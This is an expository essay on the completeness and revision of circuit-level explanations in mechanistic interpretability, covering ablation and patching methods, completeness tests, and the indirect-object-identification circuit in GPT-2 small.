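# Completeness and revision of circuit-level explanations of neural networks

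## What a circuit-level explanation of a neural network is

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic, using numerical settings learned from examples rather than chosen by a programmer. A circuit-level explanation identifies the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour and describes what each part computes and how the parts combine. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such explanations. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to reverse engineering software, where a programmer tries to recover readable source code from a compiled file of machine instructions.

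A person can have every instruction in a compiled program and still not know what the program does, and the same is true of a neural network. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can record every weight and intermediate value in a network. They attribute the difficulty of understanding it to "complexity" rather than "opacity". For example, knowing that a weight is exactly 0.0317 doesn't help anyone answer the questions they have about the network's behaviour.

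Even small neural networks can be hard to understand. *AlgZoo*, a collection that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released in January 2026, contains networks with only 8 to 1,408 parameters, whereas large language models have billions. The weights of the largest *AlgZoo* network would fit on a couple of printed pages, but ARC judges that the field is not close to fully understanding these networks, at least in ARC's demanding sense of the phrase. An explanation must therefore be something other than the list of weights, even when the list is short.

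### The parts of a network

A network consists of layers that run in order. Its weights are numbers set by training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. The simplest unit, a neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Without that last step, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of multiplication and addition. The step lets networks compute more complex functions, but it also makes them hard to interpret.

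Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that handles text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position in the row a transformer maintains a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which starts out as a representation of the token at that position. Each later component takes this list as input and adds its own output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the state of the stream after layer $\ell$ as a sum:

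$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the starting representation, and the other terms are what the attention heads and MLP in each layer $k$ add.

An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. It computes a score for each position up to the current one, converts the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds information from those positions to the stream in those proportions. Elhage and colleagues observed that the weights that determine which positions a head draws on are separate from the weights that determine what it copies, so researchers can study them separately. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer is a bank of neurons that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the transformer converts the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token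 in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most probable next token.

Because the stream is a running sum, the output of an early component remains available to every later component. Researchers therefore draw the network as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge wherever the output of one can reach the input of another. The number of nodes depends on how finely they divide the network. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted between 234 and 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks in each of their five main language models. Dividing the MLP blocks into single neurons gave them between 229,376 and 350,208 nodes. Even 234 nodes have about $10^{70}$ possible subsets, which is too many to test one by one.

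### Circuits and explanations

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out a given behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which a language model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using only two components. An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the mixture of the two words by raising the logit of "Prize".

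The circuit consists of the head, the neuron and the connections between them. The circuit-level explanation also includes an account of what they do. In this case, the head copies the previous word and the neuron detects the pair. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly divides the field's work into a phase of finding the subset and a phase of interpreting it.

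Circuits also differ in how much behaviour they cover. Barez and colleagues separate work that tries to reproduce a capability across a set of prompts from work that traces how a model reached its answer to one prompt. A circuit that is right for one prompt may be wrong for another, so a claim about a circuit means little unless the researcher specifies which inputs it covers.

### How researchers find and test a circuit

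Researchers start with a behaviour narrow enough to define with a set of prompts, and pair each prompt with one that differs only in the respect under study. To find where a model handles facts about landmarks, for example, Heimersheim and Nanda pair "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in". In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component's activation with its saved value, and checks whether the logit of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome". Repeating this for every component shows which ones carry the difference between the two prompts that affects the answer. Patching misses components that behave the same way on both prompts, such as one that detects only that the sentence concerns a location.

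The direction of copying affects which components a researcher finds. Copying activations from the altered prompt into a run on the original one finds components that the behaviour needs. Copying the other way finds components that are enough to restore the behaviour. On the invented Nobel circuit, with random English words as the altered prompt, the first method finds the head, the neuron and both input words. The second finds only the neuron, because restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel" but leaves a random word in place of "Peace". The second method works better when a network has two components that can each produce the behaviour alone. Disrupting either one then changes nothing, so a researcher who disrupts components one at a time may conclude that neither matters.

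Next the researcher decides how much a component must matter to be kept. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, counted single neurons and single channels of attention heads in a small language model. Fifty-three of them accounted for 90 percent of a prediction. Thirteen were necessary for the prediction, and eight were enough to produce the same token once Oskin had set everything else at that position to zero. These counts are all correct, but they measure different things, so a researcher who reports one of them as "the size of the circuit" has chosen a definition of size, perhaps without noticing.

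Patching components one by one is slow in a large model, so researchers often use approximations that score all of them at once. These approximations deserve some suspicion because the circuit they find can depend more on the method than on the task. Li and Subramani ran two such methods on the same tasks and measured the overlap between circuits as the share of components in either circuit that were in both. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 23 percent, while circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks overlapped by 56 percent.

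The next step is interpretation, which patching scores do not provide. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a component's causal relevance (changing it changes the behaviour) from its causal role (what it computes). The same drop in performance can fit several accounts of the role, partly because later components may compensate for the damage and make the measurement less clear. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the proposed operation and using it to predict what should change and what should stay the same. For example, if a head copies the previous word, changing that word should change what the head adds to the stream, but changing a word further back should not.

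Finally the researcher tests the whole circuit by ablating everything outside it. If the remaining parts reproduce the full network's behaviour, the circuit is faithful. One common score compares the logit of the right answer with the logit of a particular wrong answer. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give it as

$$100 \times \frac{d_{\text{circuit}}}{d_{\text{full}}}$$

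where $d_{\text{full}}$ is the right answer's lead over the wrong one in the full model, and $d_{\text{circuit}}$ is its lead once the researcher has ablated everything but the circuit. If the right answer leads by 4 in the full model and by 3 in the circuit alone, the circuit recovers 75 percent. Miller and colleagues identified six choices that go into any such test, among them the fineness of the cut, the token positions and the replacement value. They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same set of choices. And the score tests the parts list only. A circuit can recover 100 percent while its authors are mistaken about what every part in it does.

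### What ablation puts in place of a component

To ablate a component, a researcher replaces its output with a chosen number, because later components still need a number to add. The choice of number can determine what the circuit contains. An invented network small enough to work through by hand shows this.

The network has one input, a switch $x$ that is off (0) or on (1) equally often. Component H outputs $1 + 4x$, which is 1 when the switch is off and 5 when it is on. Component K outputs 4 whatever the input. An output neuron adds the two, subtracts 6 and turns a negative result into zero:

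$$y = \max(0,\; H + K - 6)$$

The output is 0 when the switch is off, because the sum is −1, and 3 when the switch is on. We then leave the switch on and ablate one component at a time.

| Ablation | Value in place of H | Output | Value in place of K | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Resample | 1 or 5 | 0 or 3, average 1.5 | 4 | 3 |

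Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over the set of inputs, which for H is 3. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input drawn from the set, and the researcher averages the results over many draws. The importance of H, measured as the loss in output, is 3 under zero ablation, 2 under mean ablation and 1.5 under resample ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) explains why mean and resample ablation can differ: mean ablation inserts the average activation, whereas resample ablation averages the effects of many different activations. They differ here only because the output neuron cuts off negative sums. Without the cut-off, both would give an output of 1. If the researcher chooses the replacement deliberately, as in the Louvre example, and always uses H's value from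 the run with the switch off, the output drops to 0 again.

The results for K are more troubling. K appears just as important as H under zero ablation, but ablating it makes no difference under the mean and resample methods. Miller and colleagues explain that these two methods remove information that varies across inputs and preserve what is constant. Whether K belongs to the circuit therefore depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. An explanation of how the output depends on the switch can omit K, because K carries no information about the switch. But an explanation of the whole computation of $y$ must include K, because the output neuron never rises above zero without K's constant 4.

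In a real transformer, zero ablation also tends to be harsher than mean ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that a zero may push later components that do matter outside the range of inputs they normally receive, so the researchers had to keep more components to maintain good performance. But the choice of ablation does not always change the conclusion. Li and Subramani used zero ablation in their main experiments, repeated them with mean ablation, and reached the same findings.

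### The early programme and its missing definition

The term "circuit" entered this field through work on image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims that they called speculative. The first is that networks are made up of features, which are directions in a layer's activations (often single neurons) that represent some property of the input. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, and the third is that similar features and circuits recur in different networks. Their strongest example was a family of neurons in the classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines, each at its own angle. The weights leading into such a neuron from simpler curve detectors were laid out in the shape of a curve. The team also built curve detectors by setting weights by hand, and these behaved much like the originals. They acknowledged that they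 did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

Olah and colleagues argued that circuits are "very much falsifiable", because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change. This is a stricter test than ablation because it checks the explanation of each part as well as the choice of parts. The drawback, as they admitted, is that claims about circuits are much smaller than claims about a whole model. Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to transformers in 2021, starting with models that had at most two layers and no MLP layers. Later researchers studied far larger models, but *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) notes that most successful explanations still come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs.

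Simon and colleagues note that the field has no shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Researchers instead work from the assumptions that activations encode internal variables, that layers combine these variables in circuits, and that the circuits implement algorithms people can follow at some level. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) concludes that without a formal framework nobody can objectively verify, compare or combine explanations. That seems too strong for verification, since the curve detectors passed specific tests without one. The claim is harder to dispute for comparison, and a researcher cannot tell from a list of passed tests when an explanation is complete.

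Three questions therefore apply to any published circuit. The first is whether it is complete. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can identify a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. The second is whether it will last, since a new ablation method or a different unit of analysis may lead researchers to revise it. The third is whether other results can be measured against it. Automatic methods for finding circuits need to be scored against a known answer, and a published circuit is the obvious candidate, provided it is right.

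## What it means for an explanation to be complete

A circuit-level explanation is complete to the extent that it includes everything that contributes to the behaviour it explains. To measure completeness, a researcher needs a score for the behaviour, a set of inputs and a rule for removing parts of the network. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose all three for a task called indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, does this, and introduced the idea of testing a circuit for completeness.

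### Three tests for a circuit

Let $M$ be the whole network and $C$ the circuit. $F(C)$ is the average logit of the right name minus that of the wrong name, after the researcher mean-ablates everything outside $C$. $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the set of parts $K$.

In this notation, a circuit is faithful if

$$|F(M) - F(C)| \text{ is small}$$

Completeness requires the two scores to stay close when the researcher removes the same parts from both, whichever parts of the circuit those are:

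$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

Wang and colleagues call the quantity on the left the incompleteness score. Minimality requires every part $v$ of the circuit to make a difference in at least one situation, possibly one in which other parts are already missing:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ is large for some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\}$$

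If $K$ is empty, the completeness condition becomes the faithfulness condition, so every complete circuit is faithful, but a faithful circuit can be incomplete if it leaves out a backup component. Suppose heads A and B can each produce the right answer, and the network scores 1 if at least one of them is working and 0 if neither is. The circuit {A} is faithful because it scores 1, the same as the network. If A is removed from both, the circuit is empty and scores 0, while the network still has B and scores 1. The incompleteness score is therefore 1, the worst possible here. The circuit {A, B} is complete because it contains everything the network uses.

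On the same network, minimality keeps both A and B in the circuit. Removing A from {A, B} changes nothing as long as B is working, but the definition allows a researcher to remove B first, and removing A then lowers the score from 1 to 0. A circuit that is minimal in this sense can therefore be larger than the smallest circuit that performs the task, which here is either head alone.

The completeness test takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues' circuit has 26 heads, so there are about 67 million possible sets $K$ even if each head counts as a single part. They tried random sets, then whole groups of heads with the same function, and finally a greedy search that built up the set part by part to make the gap as wide as possible. Their circuit looked complete under the first two methods but failed under the greedy search. Because these methods test only some of the sets, they can show that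 a circuit is incomplete but not that it is complete.

Even a search through every subset would miss omitted heads whose effects cancel. Suppose a network's score is the sum of 1 from head A, 0.5 from head P and −0.5 from head N. The circuit {A} passes because it matches the network both with A in place (1 and 1) and with A removed (0 and 0), even though P and N each affect the score. The test removes only parts of the circuit, so it never removes P without N. This is a realistic worry, since Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that push against the right answer. Errors can also cancel across inputs, because $F$ is an average.

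### Another meaning of the word

If the network instead needs both heads and scores 0 when either is missing, the circuit {A} alone scores 0, so it isn't even faithful. A faithfulness test can easily detect omissions from an AND arrangement like this one, but it can't detect omissions from an OR arrangement.

Several papers use "completeness" for a simpler test. The researcher removes the circuit from the network and checks whether the behaviour collapses. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, apply it to a small language model that they designed to be easy to interpret. Their measure is

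$$\frac{P_{\text{ablated}}}{P_{\text{full}}}$$

where $P_{\text{full}}$ is the probability that the intact model gives to the right next word, and $P_{\text{ablated}}$ is the probability that remains once they have set the circuit's neurons to zero. The ideal value is 0. For a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something to eat, the model gave "eat" a probability of 0.98. A circuit of 11 neurons reproduced 95 percent of that on its own, and its removal score was 0.2. So without those 11 neurons the model still gave "eat" a probability of about 0.2, and something outside the circuit must have supplied it.

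This removal test is one case of the test that Wang and colleagues defined, where $K$ is the whole circuit. Removing $K$ then leaves an empty circuit, and if an empty circuit scores 0, the incompleteness score is the network's score without $C$. The table below applies both tests to the circuit {A} in three networks that each score 1 when intact. In the third, an ADDER, the score is the sum of the heads' contributions, which are 0.5 each.

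| How A and B combine | {A} alone | Network without A | Faithfulness test | Removal test | Largest incompleteness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | Pass | Fail | 1 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | Fail | Pass | 1 |
| ADDER | 0.5 | 0.5 | Half | Half | 0.5 |

The removal test and the test over all subsets give the same results on the OR network, where {A} fails both and {A, B} passes both. Their results differ on the AND network. Removing A destroys the behaviour there, so {A} gets a perfect removal score even though A alone cannot produce the behaviour.

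Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, prove a general version of this. They use the removal test, citing the concern that a small sample of subsets gives unreliable results. The smallest circuit that is as faithful as possible contains every AND and ADDER connection but only one connection from each OR gate. The smallest circuit that does as well as possible on the removal test contains every OR and ADDER connection but only one from each AND gate. A circuit that does as well as possible on both tests must therefore contain every AND, OR and ADDER connection.

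The proof assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output, and its conclusion can fail otherwise. Suppose the OR network also has an earlier component S, whose output both A and B need. The circuit {S, A} scores 1 alone, so it is faithful. Removing S and A from the network lowers the score to 0, because B needs S's output, so the circuit also passes the removal test. Only the test over subsets detects that the circuit omits B, because removing $K$ = {A} from each leaves the circuit with a score of 0 and the network with a score of 1. Real transformers contain many such chains, so a high faithfulness score and a low removal score aren't enough to call a circuit complete.

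Chen and colleagues also offer a way to find the missing parts. They patch in both directions, disrupting components in a normal run and restoring them in a disrupted one. Connections that only the disrupting search finds count as AND, those that only the restoring search finds count as OR, and those that both find count as ADDER. When they tested this on GPT-2 small with the indirect-object task, removing one OR connection had little effect, removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, and removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. The OR connections into a component came almost entirely from components with the same function, as one would expect if they were redundant.

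Leaving out redundant components also makes a circuit partly arbitrary, since the search may keep either of two interchangeable components. Chen and colleagues ran their searches with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which the resulting circuits differed. For one search method and circuits of 1,000 connections, circuits from the disrupting search alone differed by about 90 more connections, on average, than circuits from the two-way search. Circuits from the two-way search were no more faithful, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. It's hard to see how they could have been, since the redundant components that the two-way search adds don't affect a faithfulness score.

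### Inputs, behaviours, share of the network and depth

All these tests take the inputs and the score as given. An explanation can do well on them and still cover too few inputs, too little of the behaviour or too little of the network, or give too shallow a description of what it covers.

Wang and colleagues generated their inputs from 15 sentence templates, filled with random names, places and objects. The circuit relies on detecting which name occurs twice, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name as well. GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.7 percent on the ordinary sentences. They found this weakness by reasoning from the circuit, which counts in favour of their explanation. But some heads behaved in ways they never do on the templates, and Wang and colleagues say they don't fully understand what happens on these inputs.

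Smaller changes to the inputs can matter too. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an automatic method found a circuit in GPT-2 using sentences about two people. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences about three people. Because 0.07 is already so poor, we can't infer much from the drop about how a good circuit would transfer. More surprisingly, a circuit that the same method found using sentences with added filler scored 0.33 on the plain two-person sentences, well above the 0.07 of the circuit found using those sentences.

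The choice of score limits which behaviour the explanation covers. $F$ compares two names and ignores every other word. GPT-2 small gives the right name a probability of only 49 percent on average, so a circuit could match the network's $F$ exactly and still be wrong about where most of the remaining probability goes. Ignoring other words also tends to hide errors. Wang and colleagues report that the model ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent on the task, probably because a third word can also beat the right name when the model can choose any word. The failures on the remaining fifth of the prompts are also part of the model's behaviour, and an account of how it finds the right name doesn't explain them.

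The circuit contains 1.1 percent of the pairs of heads and token positions. That small share isn't a defect in itself, because most of a network may be irrelevant to a narrow task. Untested parts, however, can make an explanation incomplete. Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers running whenever they tested the circuit, so the MLPs contributed to its faithfulness score. When they knocked out every MLP layer after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The circuit is therefore not a complete list of the components involved, even if it includes nearly all the attention heads.

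Depth is how much detail an explanation gives about each part. A slide rule, which multiplies by adding lengths on a logarithmic scale, gives the same product as long multiplication. A description of the slide rule would therefore predict the answers of someone using long multiplication but be wrong about how they reached them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) therefore distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which compares outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which is much stricter because it also requires the intermediate values the explanation predicts at each layer to match the network's own. A list of heads predicts no intermediate values until someone adds an account of what each head computes.

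### Whether a complete explanation needs every detail

Philosophers who study mechanisms, mainly in biology, have argued about how deep an explanation has to go. Craver, in *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), places models of a mechanism on a continuum. At one end is a sketch, which has gaps. Its author may mark them with question marks or, worse, cover them with words like "encode", "process" or "inhibit" that name an activity without explaining how it happens. At the other end is an ideally complete description, which includes every part, property, activity and feature of organisation relevant to any aspect of the phenomenon. Craver thought that few if any models reach that end, and that any that did would be "utterly unilluminating to human beings".

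Circuit research also uses words of this kind. Wang and colleagues call one group of heads "S-Inhibition Heads" because these heads stop later heads from attending to the repeated name (S stands for the subject of the sentence). The label has content, since experiments showed that the heads pass on both the name and its position. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't understand why these heads attend where they do, so that part of the explanation is still what Craver calls a sketch.

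Neuroscientists are far from a complete description of a brain, but a neural network's weights already supply every detail of the network. Completeness can't mean including every detail, because a copy of the weights would then be a perfect explanation, even though it doesn't distinguish the details relevant to the behaviour from the rest.

Critics have charged Craver and his allies with holding that adding detail always improves an explanation. In *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, Levy and Bechtel (2013) argue that scientists often explain a system by its pattern of connections and deliberately leave out what the parts are made of. Their example is research on network motifs, small wiring patterns that recur in biological networks. In one motif, a gene acts on a target both directly and through a third gene, and the target needs both signals. The target therefore switches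 on late but switches off at once, whatever molecules are involved. The OR network can be explained the same way. Removing one head does no harm because either head is enough, and a full account of each head's weights would add nothing to that explanation.

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argue that a very simplified model can explain why many different systems behave alike if there is an argument showing that the details that distinguish those systems don't matter. Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that their account risks becoming the familiar view that the features the systems share explain their behaviour. The dispute affects how a researcher should explain why networks with different weights end up with the same behaviour. On Batterman and Rice's view, the researcher needs to show that the differences are irrelevant, and can do so partly by changing the weights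 and observing the effect. If Lange is right, the researcher must find what the networks have in common. On either view, even a perfect description of one network would not explain why the others behave the same way.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies the charge and points out that his 2006 essay already called ideally complete descriptions unwieldy. He and David Kaplan later replied more fully that only relevant details improve an explanation, and that what is relevant depends on the phenomenon, which they treat as a contrast between one outcome and another. In *Explanatory completeness and idealization in large brain simulations*, Miłkowski (2016) argues similarly that explanatory models, including computer models of the brain, should contain only what is causally relevant.

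This reply suits circuit research well, because $F$ already measures a contrast between "Mary" and "John". A head that raised the logits of all names equally would be irrelevant to why the model says "Mary" rather than "John", but relevant to why it says "Mary" rather than "the". A circuit that omits the head can therefore be complete for the first question and incomplete for the second. Craver insists that once the question is fixed, whether a part is relevant is an objective fact. In a network, an experiment can often settle it. Fixing the question takes some care, though, because the choice between zero and mean ablation can also determine which parts count as relevant.

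Even if only relevant details count, a researcher still has to show that none are missing. Baetu (2015), in *The Completeness of Mechanistic Explanations*, notes that existing accounts don't specify how to do this, and proposes simulating mathematical models to test whether the known parts are sufficient for the phenomenon. The counterpart in circuit research is to run the circuit alone. The OR network shows the limit of such tests, because head A is sufficient for the behaviour but an explanation that mentions only A is incomplete.

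It is also unclear how much detail counts as relevant. If a head is relevant to the answer, then presumably the weights that make it behave as it does are relevant too, and the explanation would again have to include every detail. A sensible place to stop is where more detail would not change any answer to the question, given what the explanation already says. If a head copies whatever name it attends to, its roughly 200,000 weights add nothing to the explanation of why the model ranks "Mary" above "John". Wang and colleagues tested whether their three main name-copying heads do this by checking whether the name being copied was among the five tokens each head favoured most. For each head, it was more than 95 percent of the time. In the remaining cases, "it copies the name" is not an adequate description, and the explanation would have to cover the weights.

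## How complete the best-known language-model circuit is

According to Miller and colleagues, the most studied circuit in a language model is the one that Wang and colleagues published for indirect object identification. A model can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" by listing the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small carry out these three steps.

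### How the 26 heads work

| Group | Heads | Position | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and record where it is |
| Previous token | 2 | "went" | Copy "John" onto the word that follows it |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Attend to "went", which now carries a trace of "John", and so also signal the repeat and its place |
| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | Read that signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
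| Name mover | 3 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | Take over the copying when the name movers are missing |

To separate the two signals that the S-inhibition heads pass on, the repeated name and its position, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from sentences that reversed the position, or that randomised or reversed the name. The right name's average lead over the wrong one was close to

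$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for a random name and −1 for a reversed one. With both signals intact the formula gives 3.30, and the measured lead was 3.55. With both reversed it gives −3.30, and the measured lead was −3.16, so the model then prefers "John". Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name itself. Wang and colleagues still could not say exactly what the position signal encodes, though they suspected it was the distance between the two occurrences.

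### What the original study left open

The circuit alone scored a lead of 3.10, which is 87 percent of the network's 3.56. But it failed the greedy search, which found sets of heads whose removal opened a gap of up to 3.09 between circuit and network, almost as large as the whole score. One of these sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret such mixtures.

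They also tried a simpler circuit with 13 of the full circuit's 26 heads and no negative or backup name movers. Its score was within about 0.1 of the network's, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Removing random heads or whole groups showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, and the full circuit was more robust to these removals. But the greedy search, which looks for the worst removals, found similarly large gaps in both.

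Parts of the explanation also lacked support. Wang and colleagues did not have time to check the weights of the duplicate token and induction heads. Induction heads normally help to continue a repeated sequence, but here they point to an earlier word, and nobody had worked out how. The team also chose the eight backup heads using a cut-off they called arbitrary, an effect above 2 percent once the name movers were removed. Four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names, one favoured "John", and one attended to the second "John" and lowered its logit.

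### Heads that push back and heads that step in

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the right name's lead fell by only 5 percent because other heads compensated, an effect now known as self-repair. The researchers guessed that the circuit's negative heads hedge against large errors, and that its backup heads come from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network.

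*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) found a more general role for the stronger negative head, 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero). Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because it is already in the text. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. On the indirect-object task, the name movers predict "Mary", which is also already in the text, and head 10.7 lowers its logit in the same way.

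To measure how much of the head this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything it does except copy suppression and ran the model on ordinary web text. They compared predictions using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another that is zero when the two are identical. The share explained is

$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head ablated}}}$$

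where each $D$ is the average divergence from the intact model's predictions. The result was 76.9 percent. They did not explain when the head suppresses a word or how strongly, and about a quarter of its effect remains unaccounted for. Even so, this was a real improvement on the published circuit. It replaced a guess about one task with a mechanism that operates across the model's training text.

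Copy suppression also explains some of the self-repair. Once the name movers are removed, nothing predicts "Mary" strongly, so the negative heads have little to suppress and the score partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39 percent of the self-repair to the two negative heads. The backup heads use a different mechanism, attending less to names while the name movers are copying them and more when the copying stops.

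In October 2026 a further study questioned whether "repair" is the right word. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, point out that deleting a component tests only one strength of disturbance. It cannot distinguish a head that switches on in an emergency from one that always responds in proportion to its input. They therefore varied the strength. They paired sentences that had the two names exchanged, and moved the outputs of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in steps from their normal value ($\lambda = 1$), through the midpoint ($\lambda = 0$), to their value on the partner sentence ($\lambda = -1$). At each step they measured $E_r$, the contribution of a later head $r$ to the right name's lead. An emergency switch would produce a flat line and then a rise. Most heads instead followed

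$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is the head's contribution when the name movers favour neither name. A negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that the head works against the name movers in the intact model, and that its opposition weakens as their signal does. For head 10.7 the slope is −0.886, so taking away the name movers' signal raises the head's contribution by 0.886 logits.

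Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach fitted this description, and all seven had negative slopes. One of them, 10.0, is itself a name mover. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, "backup" describes how these heads behave after an ablation, and a complete account of the intact network has to include heads that oppose the name movers on every sentence. Ablating a name mover would also not measure its importance cleanly, because the ablation removes the opposition to it as well.

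The evidence is much better for head 10.7 than for the backups. Of the eight published backup heads, two had slopes indistinguishable from zero, and two are in the same layer as the ablated name movers, where the intervention can't affect them. The other four had slopes between −0.018 and −0.127. Ahmad and colleagues count a fifth, head 11.6, which isn't in the published circuit. They acknowledge that their additional doses fell between the ones they had fitted, so the results support a smooth response but don't prove that it is linear.

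The groups can also change with training. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small on indirect-object sentences. After three passes through the data, backup head 10.10 behaved like a name mover, and its direct contribution had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. The negative heads also grew stronger, although they lower the right answer's score.

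### A score that depends on the test

Wang and colleagues drew their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads, as Miller and colleagues noticed in 2024. This leaves every connection among the circuit's 26 heads working, including those missing from the diagram. Cutting individual connections is a stricter test. Miller and colleagues concluded that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on the ablation used to test it.

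Later measurements of the same circuit vary widely. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), which uses the circuit as the reference for testing an automatic method, replaced the outputs of the other heads with outputs from altered sentences. The published circuit then scored higher than the whole of GPT-2 small. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) used a scale on which the full network scores 1 and a fully ablated one scores 0. The circuit scored 0.956 under mean ablation, 0.644 under resample ablation, and 0.906 under optimal ablation, which replaces each missing component with a constant trained to keep the output close to the full model's. Depending on the ablation method, the circuit appears nearly perfect or appears to miss about a third of the behaviour.

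### The object in the sentence

All these scores are averages, which can hide sentences on which the circuit does badly. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst cases by pairing each of 1,000 task sentences with each of 1,000 altered sentences, which supplied the replacement values. They computed the KL divergence between circuit and model for each of the million pairs. The average was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. For comparison, a published circuit that completes phrases such as "lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year had an average of 2.09 and a maximum of 5.31, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

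The indirect-object circuit often did worst on sentences involving a kiss or a necklace. Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso suggested that components outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active around romantic objects. Their test was stricter than the original one because the altered sentence could have a different object and place as well as different names. But they used only eight objects, so the circuit may do even worse on others.

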